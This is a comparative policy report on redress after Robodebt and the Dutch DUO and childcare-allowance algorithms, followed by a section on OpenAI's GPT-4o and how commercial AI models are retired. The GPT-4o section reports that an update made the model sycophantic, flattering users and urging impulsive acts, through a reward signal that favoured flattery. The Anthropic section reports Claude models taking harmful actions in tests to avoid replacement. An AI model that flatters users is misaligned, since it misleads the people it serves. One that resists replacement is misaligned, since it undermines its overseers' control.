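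Excluding group 4 is the most questionable choice. Five people objected to it, and Justice Beach thought it fair because DHS had never raised an unlawful debt against the group. But these people had done what DHS told them to do, tracking down old payslips in response to a letter that, Holmes found, DHS had sent without considering whether it had the legal power to ask for them. Some may also have owed very little. Holmes noted that nobody knows how many of the debts people eventually paid were too small to cover the cost of collecting them.

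People also had to register by 6 March 2026 or get nothing, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The first settlement had no such requirement. Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, says in *New robodebt class action settlement* that the notices went out by post, email, text message or online government inbox. Unread letters and online messages had contributed to many of the debts, so some people probably missed this notice too. One objector pointed out that many in the group are vulnerable and unlikely to realise they have to register. The judge accepted late registrations until 15 May.

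Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered by the time of the approval. The company that helped fund the appeal takes a commission of A$35 million from the A$475 million, leaving roughly A$440 million. On the evidence before him, Justice Beach expected this to be enough to pay individual claims at close to their full value. Any money left over goes back to the government.

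Fixed compensation payments should be complete by February 2027 and individual ones by the end of July 2028. In September 2026 parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill* to clear the way. Without such changes, the government could have counted the compensation as income and cut a claimant's current benefits. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income* says an income tax exemption is to follow by mid-2027, and that the law firm running the scheme expected to make the first payments before the end of 2026.

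### Corruption findings against two officials

Holmes referred six people to the federal National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), naming them in a sealed chapter of her report. The NACC at first declined to investigate. Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the NACC argued the royal commission had already fully explored their conduct, and that the NACC itself could not punish anyone or add useful recommendations. It later reversed this decision and opened an investigation in April 2025.

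The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its conclusions on 11 March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. This is compatible with Holmes's criticism of him, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

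The watchdog did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it judged that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Its power to compel answers had helped establish what happened, but a criminal court could not hear key admissions that witnesses made under that power. Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017. She told Michael West Media that the outcome was "grossly disappointing" (*‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026).

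The investigators made no recommendations of their own. They considered that the royal commission's proposals on budget procedures and dealing with the Ombudsman were enough to prevent a repeat, and that the government had since carried them out.

### The recommendations on automated decisions

Progress has been slower on automation. Holmes made 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023). In Recommendation 17.1, Holmes asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Holmes also recommended that people affected by an automated decision have a clear way to seek a review, and that departments explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automation and how it works. Departments should also make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine, which the Dutch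 government refused to do with SyRI.

Under recommendation 17.2, the government would consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. To address weaknesses that let Robodebt continue, Holmes also proposed that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-level rulings on social security, and that parliament restore the six-year limit on recovering old benefit debts that it had abolished in 2016. Neither 17.1 nor 17.2 would require an agency to tell the people affected when it stops using a system or finds it unlawful.

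The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle. Holmes's 57th, which is unnumbered, proposes repealing the section of the freedom of information law that protects Cabinet documents, such as the misleading 2015 proposal. Cabinet documents would then be kept secret only where there is a specific public interest in doing so.

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a framework for automated decisions. In July 2026 the government gave the attorney-general the job of developing one, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. By late November 2026, more than three years after the royal commission's report, there was still no government bill.

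Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September. It would implement both recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Agencies would have to assess the risks of automated systems, tell people when software had been used to decide their case, and explain the decision. The bill would also generally prevent agencies from automating decisions that call for judgement. It was still before parliament in late November. The government was unlikely to support it because it was working on its own safeguards, as reported in Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). A spokesperson for the attorney-general said consultations were continuing.

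Chaney's bill might not have stopped Robodebt, at least not straight away. Dividing an annual total by 26 takes no judgement, and officials who concealed a legal opinion from the Ombudsman could have written a reassuring risk assessment. Publishing the rule would probably have done more, because anyone who knew how the benefit worked could have found the flaw in a few minutes with an example like the woman who worked for half the year.

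From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to include key details of their automated decision-making in their privacy policies, according to *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A privacy policy normally describes what an organisation does now, so someone with a debt from a retired program would probably find no mention of that program there.

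## Two Dutch repayment schemes after an algorithm was stopped

The Netherlands is running two redress schemes for people it wrongly treated as benefit cheats. In one, the student finance agency DUO is repaying about 10,000 students without checking whether any of them cheated, much as Australia refunded Robodebts. In the other, officials have reviewed the cases of about 69,000 parents who sought redress over childcare allowance and recognised 43,753 as victims. Both scandals involved risk-scoring software that disproportionately selected people with a migration background for inspection. The software caused much more of the harm in the student case, which is largely why DUO could repay everyone.

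### How DUO chose whom to visit

DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs) pays Dutch student grants, with a higher rate for students who live away from their parents. *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter from education minister Eppo Bruins to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, explains the four steps DUO used from 2012 to June 2023 to find students who claimed the higher rate while living at home. Software scored every student on the higher rate and sorted them into six risk categories. DUO staff picked students from the list to check. A contractor visited the address or made inquiries in the neighbourhood. If DUO decided from the contractor's report that the student did not live there, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

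Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, print the whole formula:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + correction)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. Students received more points the younger they were and the closer they lived to their parents. The correction, at most 30 points, depended on the student's age in different records and on the time since leaving home. DUO treated a total of 60 or more as high risk.

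A 23-year-old who lives three kilometres from her parents gets 55 points for this. If no correction applies, she scores 66 on a basic vocational course and counts as high risk. The same student at a research university scores 44 and counts as medium risk.

### Who examined the algorithm

In June 2023 the broadcaster NOS and the investigative outlet Investico reported that students from ethnic minorities faced fraud accusations noticeably more often than others. They had interviewed 32 lawyers who had handled a total of 376 cases, according to DutchNews' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024). The minister at the time, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the risk selection immediately, as he later told the Tweede Kamer, and DUO switched to random checks.

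DUO first responded that the algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality, and Dijkgraaf passed this on to the Tweede Kamer. This was true, but the formula used other characteristics that were linked to migration background. Students in vocational education and students living within ten kilometres of their parents were more likely to have a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. Age partly offset this, because older students more often had such a background and got fewer points.

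The ministry then commissioned the accountancy firm PwC to work on the question, and DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit, a non-profit. Neither had data on students' backgrounds at first. The national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, later linked its records on migration background to DUO's data on each step of the checks, according to a May 2024 letter to the Tweede Kamer. Algorithm Audit analysed the linked data.

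The software rated students with a non-European background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff then picked them for a home visit six times as often. If staff had visited the same share of high-risk students whatever their background, the gap would have stayed at roughly two to one, so their selection seems to have made it about three times as large. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials widened the gap on purpose. The work instructions may explain some of it, because they told staff to skip student houses but not students who rent a room from a relative or in an ordinary flat.

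Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good justification. DUO's random checks in 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education did not predict abuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only for students in higher education. The extra points for vocational students therefore had no sound basis, and since 2017 DUO had held data that could have revealed this.

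PwC concluded that the ministry and DUO had not evaluated the process or acted properly on earlier warnings. In a letter on 1 March 2024, Dijkgraaf told the Tweede Kamer that the checks had discriminated indirectly, and the government apologised. He also noted that the software followed fixed rules, did not learn and used no artificial intelligence.

After pressure from journalists, the government disclosed the end date, the reason, the four steps and the numbers affected. Outsiders could also publish the complete points table, which never happened with SyRI. The government has not given up risk-based checks. Bruins planned a new algorithm and promised that an independent expert would test it.

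### Why DUO is repaying everyone

In November 2024 Bruins decided to reverse every fine and every reclaimed grant that resulted from the risk selection between 2012 and June 2023. The students' share is about €47 million, or some €4,700 each. The €61 million often given in news reports also includes €14 million for administration.

Bruins reasoned that a court would probably refuse to consider what inspectors had seen on home visits, because DUO had chosen which students to visit through a discriminatory process. A court in Overijssel had refused such evidence in one case on 29 October. DUO usually had no other evidence, and it could no longer check where somebody had lived in 2015. Without the evidence, a decision against a student could not be upheld, whether or not the student had cheated.

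Around 80 cases were still before the courts, and most of the rest had closed years earlier. Bruins thought DUO would have to reopen the closed cases on request, because students could not have known about the discrimination at the time. He preferred to reverse them all without waiting for requests, which he also expected to be cheaper. Otherwise, he wrote, students would have to go to court to get their rights.

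He admitted that some students who had deliberately abused the grant would get their money back, and called this socially undesirable. The reason an inspector visited a house does not change what the inspector found there. The same is true of evidence from any unlawful search, but courts exclude some of it because agencies would otherwise have little reason to obey the rules.

Repaying everyone has still been slow. In February 2025 Bruins planned to transfer about €200,000 to a first group, some of whom had asked for their money, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). DUO began the general repayments that September and expects to finish in 2028, five years after it stopped using the algorithm. It has to find each old decision, recalculate it and work out whether the student also missed out on later grant payments.

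Repayment does not cover damage, such as the stress and mental health problems that many students reported. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a later education minister, Rianne Letschert, accepted that the state was also liable for this damage and set out a further scheme.

| Group | Students | Offer | Who makes contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited between 2012 and 2023, no penalty | About 12,000 | €500 | DUO |
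| Visited between 2012 and 2023 and penalised | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment | DUO |
| Visited during pilots between 2009 and 2012 | At most 4,000 | As above, depending on whether DUO penalised them | The student |

The €500 is unusual because it goes to people who lost no money. DUO wronged students by how it selected them for inspection, so everyone selected that way has a claim, including students whom the inspectors cleared.

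Students who accept a fixed sum give up any further claim. Those who choose an individual assessment permanently lose the fixed offer and may end up with less, which will probably deter some students with real losses. The government is paying for independent legal advice to help them choose. DUO will assess the claims itself, although students questioned whether it could be objective. The scheme should cost about €80 million, around half of it for administration, and run until 2030.

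### What went wrong with childcare allowance

The algorithm was only one of several causes of the childcare benefits scandal. Dutch parents can receive an allowance that covers part of the cost of childcare. Frimpong, drawing on Amnesty International, describes a self-learning model that the tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to pick out claims that might be fraudulent. Instead of using a fixed points table like DUO's, the model learned from earlier claims which features tended to go with mistakes or fraud. Officials still chose which features to give it, including nationality.

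Frimpong says the model counted dual nationality as a risk. The Dutch data protection authority, which investigated in 2020, described the feature as whether the applicant was Dutch. It separately criticised the tax authority for keeping records of Dutch parents' second nationalities. Either way, the model used nationality directly, whereas DUO's formula used only facts that correlated with migration background.

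A high score sent a claim to a member of staff for checking. The check could be ruinous because of how the tax authority read the law. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, with the allowance covering €10,000 and the mother paying €2,000. If she could prove only €1,800 of her payments, the authority reclaimed the whole €10,000. This all-or-nothing approach could also ruin parents whom no algorithm had selected. The country's highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019.

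Officials caused further harm. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped the allowance for all its customers and then ignored the documents parents sent in. They also refused an affordable repayment plan to parents they labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence (*opzet/grove schuld*). In 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in an internal memo that the authority had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. The memo became public only in 2020. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for redress.

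These distinctions determine who gets money. The redress law covers parents who suffered from officials' bias, from the harsh application of the rules, or from an unjustified label of intent or gross negligence, whether or not the model selected them. A mother whom the model flagged because of her nationality, but whose papers a member of staff found to be in order, suffered discrimination and probably gets nothing. The mother in the example above, who lost €10,000 over €200, has a claim even if a routine check brought up her file. If the government had treated the scandal as purely algorithmic, it would have compensated the first mother and missed the second.

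### The €30,000 payment and the full assessment

In December 2020 ministers agreed to pay every wronged parent at least €30,000. A special agency, UHT, pays this amount if a quick check suggests that the parent is a victim. It then assesses the parent's allowance year by year and pays more if the compensation due is higher. The government also cancels recognised victims' debts to public bodies and pays off their arrears on private debts from that period, according to an answer to the Tweede Kamer. Parents with further losses, such as a home or career, can claim extra damages.

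UHT had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, apart from a few exceptional cases and late applications. Officials reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that about 60 per cent of recognised victims ended up with exactly €30,000, and that the average was €40,400. Almost 1,900 parents received more than €90,000.

The quick check rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, a third of the total. These parents would have received nothing if the government had relied on the quick check alone. Another 92 were recognised only after they objected to the result of the full assessment.

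At the end of 2025, parents were waiting for decisions on 8,703 objections. The law allows 12 weeks for a decision, plus one six-week extension, but the advisory committee's part alone takes 21 weeks on average. Judges had set UHT a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. Parents can claim penalty payments when UHT is late.

By the end of 2025 the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion. The €30,000 payments and the top-ups from the full assessments made up a little over €1.7 billion of that. The rest includes help with debts and other support for families, as well as overhead. UHT had the equivalent of 2,320 full-time staff at the start of 2025. The government has set aside €11.6 billion in total.

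### Where the childcare scheme stands in late 2026

Most of the remaining work concerns extra damages. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, nearly 20,000 parents had applied by March 2026, shortly before the deadline at the end of that month, and 286 more applied in the following two months. Their two main options are to tell their story to SGH, a foundation that calculates a sum from it, or to list their losses themselves on MijnHerstel, a government website.

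Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four out of five parents choose SGH, although MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month and SGH takes about three times as long. Parents may prefer to talk to a foundation rather than fill in another government form. The ministry had hoped that more of them would choose MijnHerstel. SGH was finishing about 300 cases a month in September and needed to finish at least 675.

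The cabinet wanted to make an offer to every parent entitled to extra damages by the end of 2027. Palmen told parliament in October that this target was under pressure because objections and damages claims were progressing slowly (Tweede Kamer's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026)). In a debate two days later, she said each year of delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Palmen did not want a delay, but the newspaper reported that the scheme would probably miss the date.

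Who counts as a victim is also still unsettled. By Frimpong's account, youth protection services removed children from more than 1,600 of the affected homes. The government had promised to review all those cases, but in September it emerged that this would not happen for now, as EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported. On 25 November a court in The Hague published a ruling that held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, who had brought the case, according to the parliamentary questions of Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. If other courts follow the ruling, the scheme could face thousands more claims for harm that is much harder to put a price on than an allowance.

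### Paying everyone or assessing each case

DUO's students do not have to prove anything or even apply for repayment, which matters because people who distrust an agency are unlikely to send it forms. But repaying them will take until 2028, although blanket repayment is usually defended as quick as well as easy on victims. Delays in repayment evidently come from reconstructing old decisions as well as from judging people.

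Individual assessment could not have improved accuracy in the student case, because DUO could no longer prove who had lived where. The childcare files contained more to assess. The full assessment found 14,805 parents whom the quick check had missed, but it did not change the amount for the many parents whom the quick check had recognised and who ended up with exactly €30,000.

Paying every applicant without checking their claims could have saved the government money if the number of applicants had stayed the same. Around 25,000 of the 69,000 applicants were not recognised as victims, and giving each of them €30,000 would have cost roughly €760 million, a small part of the €11.6 billion budget. But hundreds of thousands of families receive childcare allowance, and an unconditional €30,000 would have attracted many who had never had a problem. DUO did not face this difficulty because it knew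 whom it had penalised and could repay each of them what it had taken.

Fixed sums work badly for severe losses. By March 2026, SGH had concluded more than 1,700 settlements for extra damages, averaging over €76,000. The parents who received them were probably among the worst affected, so the average is a poor guide to other parents' losses. But a flat €30,000 would have left these parents far short. Raising it enough to cover their losses would have meant paying most parents several times what they lost.

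The sensible course for an agency that took money unlawfully is to return it to everyone without an application, and separately offer an individual assessment to those who say they lost more. DUO's plan comes close to this. Its main flaw is that students must give up the €2,000 before they know what an assessment would bring. If DUO made the €2,000 a minimum, like the €30,000 in the childcare scheme, students with serious losses could ask for an assessment without risking that money, although more assessments would raise the cost.

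### The records that redress depends on

For blanket repayment, an agency needs a reliable list of the people affected that shows how it chose each of them. Bruins's decision covers students chosen through the risk selection. It seems to exclude students whom DUO fined after its random checks in 2014 or 2017, and DUO can distinguish the two groups only with a selection log. DUO also needs each student's current postal address and bank account, the amount it took, the dates, and whether the student stayed registered at the address, which determines whether it owes them further grant money.

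DUO's records were incomplete. In April 2024 it could send apology letters to only about 5,000 of the roughly 22,000 students whom inspectors had visited, because it could no longer use the others' details. By April 2026 DUO had a precise picture of all of these students, according to Letschert, who did not explain the improvement. DUO has no precise list of students from the 2009 to 2012 pilots, so it will rely on former students seeing a notice on its website, though some of them last dealt with DUO 15 years ago.

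Discovering the discrimination also depended on records. Statistics Netherlands could compare students by background only because DUO still had data on individual students at each step of the process after it stopped the risk selection. The Dutch social affairs ministry had deleted its SyRI risk reports, so it could not have run a scheme like DUO's if a court had ordered one.

Individual assessment needs much more. A childcare file can run from a few dozen pages to over a thousand, and officials have to black out other people's details before the parent can see it. This took 91 days on average in 2025 and 45 in early 2026. If UHT finds no record that the authority labelled a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, a parent who wants to prove that it did can ask for another search. The parent has to supply clues, such as the year and the allowance concerned, although only officials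 had the papers.

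## OpenAI's GPT-4o and the retirement of commercial AI models

OpenAI retired the GPT-4o model from its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 13 February 2026. Many GPT-4o users campaigned to keep it, whereas benefit claimants in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands had wanted the systems that judged them stopped.

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to write replies. OpenAI offers its models to the public through ChatGPT and to developers through an API, which lets them connect their own software to the models. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 641 days between GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and its retirement from ChatGPT. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 of those days.

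### The update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times while it was in service. One update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

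In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave much more detail. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

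A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 6 points out of 10 and a flattering one 4, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 5.8 to 5.0. If it counts for only half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 6.5 to 5.5.

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its checks before launch missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly, and promised to publish known limitations with future updates.

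The rollback was a repair rather than a retirement, because OpenAI restored an earlier version under the same name. Still, OpenAI told the public more about GPT-4o's faults after the rollback than when it retired the model. It did not suggest in either explanation that people reconsider advice they had received from ChatGPT during those few days, when it had about 500 million weekly users.

### Removal and return in August 2025

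On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, with no period in which they could use both. After protests it brought GPT-4o back within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told subscribers they would get ample notice before any later retirement, Nairametrics (2026) reported. People on the free plan lost GPT-4o permanently and without warning.

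Subscribers who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. In September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch to another model mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. People who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support probably had such conversations often, so they were already losing some access to it months before its retirement.

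### Fifteen days' notice and two reasons

OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January, 15 days before it took effect. It said it was retiring the model because newer ones now offered the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It added that retiring models let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

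Fortune (2026) calculated that 0.1 per cent could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The real number may have been higher, because OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users nine months earlier. The percentage is also a poor measure of demand among people who had a choice. If, for example, 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users pay and only they can pick GPT-4o, then 0.1 per cent of all users is 2 per cent of those who could have picked it.

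OpenAI did not mention sycophancy or safety in the announcement, although it had raised both before. Willison, a software developer who blogged about the August removal, quoted OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI had also said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning roughly that it did not behave as its makers should want.

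Lawsuits may also have influenced the decision to retire GPT-4o. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and other plaintiffs filed similar suits that November. OpenAI did not mention these cases in its announcement, so any link to the decision is speculation.

Low usage could be the whole explanation, since OpenAI has to pay to keep each model running. It also continued to sell GPT-4o to developers, which it presumably would not have done if it thought the model too dangerous for anyone to use. But safety could still have mattered to the decision about ChatGPT, because a lonely person who talks to the model every night faces different risks from a company that uses it to sort documents. The announcement did not disclose that OpenAI had any such concerns.

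According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, some business customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. Other users could continue their old conversations, but a newer model would write the replies.

### What users asked for

Three studies looked at public posts about GPT-4o. They cover only people who chose to post, so they can't show how common the views in those posts were among all users.

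*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, all tagged #Keep4o on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described depending on it for practical purposes such as work, and some did both. More than half fitted none of the study's ten categories.

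Lai then used word lists to check whether posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were more likely to make demands about rights. Such demands appeared in 28 per cent of those posts and 15 per cent of the others. Expressions of grief had no clear link to mentions of lost choice. These results fit the idea that people resented how OpenAI removed the model as well as the loss itself, though a correlation between words in posts cannot prove it.

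In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours, mostly on X, and classified them with the help of an AI model. Emotional attachment appeared in 78 per cent of the 74 Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the 76 English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. The study did not measure these differences, and the gap could also reflect who posts on X in each language.

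Wu's study is far larger, covering 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, to sort the posts into them. Among the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, 46 per cent were calls for OpenAI to explain itself, respond to users or accept responsibility, 42 per cent were calls to keep or restore GPT-4o, and only 1 per cent were requests for compensation or another specific remedy. These shares are provisional because Wu had not yet checked how reliably the model sorted the demands.

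Users' attachment to GPT-4o is also an argument for retiring it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. Fortune reported that users disliked the newer GPT-5.2 partly because of guardrails meant to detect health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. A company that takes emotional dependence seriously can't satisfy these users by building another model like GPT-4o.

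A company can still give users time to adjust. Naito recommends gradual rollouts and a short period when both models are available, which would clearly help people who have built work routines around the old one. For people who are emotionally dependent on the old model, a longer transition might soften the loss or prolong the dependence, and none of these studies tested which. But abrupt removal is hard to defend on safety grounds if the worry is that some users are fragile.

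### What developers got

On its deprecations page, OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants. For preview models, the notice may be only about two weeks. OpenAI makes an exception to these periods for safety or compliance concerns. ChatGPT subscribers got about as much notice of GPT-4o's retirement as developers may get for a preview model.

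Developers could use several versions of GPT-4o, including chatgpt-4o-latest, which matched the version ChatGPT was using. OpenAI gave developers about three months to stop using chatgpt-4o-latest, according to VentureBeat, and removed it on 17 February 2026. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring the latest improvements to a fixed, dated version, but Wu found that, as of August 2026, the newest fixed version was still the one from November 2024. Developers could still use a version of GPT-4o after February 2026, but not the one that ChatGPT users had been trying to save.

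The fixed versions are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced this on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice instead of six, and does not explain the shorter period on its page. Other companies that sell the model set their own dates. Microsoft told customers of its Azure cloud service that it would retire two GPT-4o versions on 31 March 2026, according to one customer (Mamidgi, 2026, *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*).

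In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) measured how developers respond to such notices by searching GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved an application off a retired model. Using a hand-checked sample of 300 to correct the results, Kim estimated that 82 per cent of the changes came after the shutdown date.

| Provider | Notice for generally available models | Changes made after shutdown |
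|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | 66% |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 89% |
| Google | An earliest possible date, published at release | 64% |

A late change does not always mean that an application broke. Of the late changes that Kim's coders confirmed as genuine, 40 per cent were emergency repairs, while others involved applications that were perhaps not in active use. The provider figures also combine very different products. Still, when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a tool for building chatbots, only 13 per cent of changes came late. Developers may have planned ahead because replacing that tool meant rewriting code, but across the retirements Kim studied, longer notice generally went with fewer late changes.

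Developers get the retirement notice, but the people who use their applications usually do not. Kim found that some applications hid the failure from users. One that identified dog breeds kept returning "Golden Retriever" every time.

Researchers also lose the ability to repeat experiments on a model once it no longer runs. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6 per cent of those mentions, the model's retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication.

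Google can change a shutdown date after publishing it, as when it moved the shutdown of its Gemini 2.0 Flash models from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Its deprecations page does not show when Google announced each retirement, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that models retired before November 2025 no longer appear there.

### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

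Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives developers short notice before retiring a model but has promised more about what happens to it afterwards. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers set during training, and a company that keeps them can run the model again. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic uses heavily but does not release. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything at other AI labs.

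Anthropic promised to interview each model before retiring it, record any preferences and write a report on its deployment. It did not promise to act on the preferences or publish the report. It gave several reasons for these commitments. Some users prefer a particular model, and researchers want to study old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object. More speculatively, Anthropic thinks models might have interests of their own.

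Storing a model's weights costs little, but keeping the model available to the public is expensive, and Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Stored weights do not immediately help users who miss a model, but they leave open the possibility of its return.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it remains available to paying subscribers in Anthropic's chat service and to developers on request, so it is hardly retired by the definition used here. The model's interview answers included a wish to share its "musings" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic began publishing weekly essays by it. Anthropic acknowledges that context can bias such answers. Training also affects them, so an interview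 is weak evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything.

Anthropic did not promise to treat later models the same way. By December 2026 it had retired seven more, six with 60 to 62 days' notice and one with 114. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists their dates and replacements, but not whether Anthropic interviewed the retired models or wrote the reports.

OpenAI makes no comparable promise on its deprecations page. It tells developers that they may in some cases be able to pay for dedicated access after a model is shut down, which implies that it keeps at least some weights afterwards.

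### What a deprecation notice leaves out

OpenAI's public table gives each model's name and status, the dates of the notice and the shutdown, and a recommended replacement. In an email to customers, which one of them posted online as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI explained a batch of 2026 shutdowns in one clause: "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". Anthropic publishes much the same information in its tables, but it also acknowledges the downsides of retirement and links to its promise about model weights.

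A charity that had built an advice line on GPT-4o could learn from the table that it should switch to gpt-6-luna by 14 January 2027. The table omits OpenAI's past admission that the model could miss signs of delusion, which would be a good reason to check old conversations as well as switch. It also leaves out any account of incidents, some of which developers may have to report to authorities under newer laws, and how long OpenAI keeps its records of what the model wrote.

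Those records can be evidence in court. In July 2026 The New York Times and other news organisations asked a judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. That is a copyright case, but a family suing over a death needs the same kind of evidence, and the user's own account may not contain all of it.

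The family would also need to know which version of GPT-4o wrote the replies. OpenAI had made five major updates to it in ChatGPT by May 2025, all under the same name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in its safety documents. Even a complete set of weights would not be enough to reconstruct a particular conversation. OpenAI would also have to keep dated records of its standing instructions to the model and of any switch between models partway through, because the replies depended on both.

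## What studies of many retirements found

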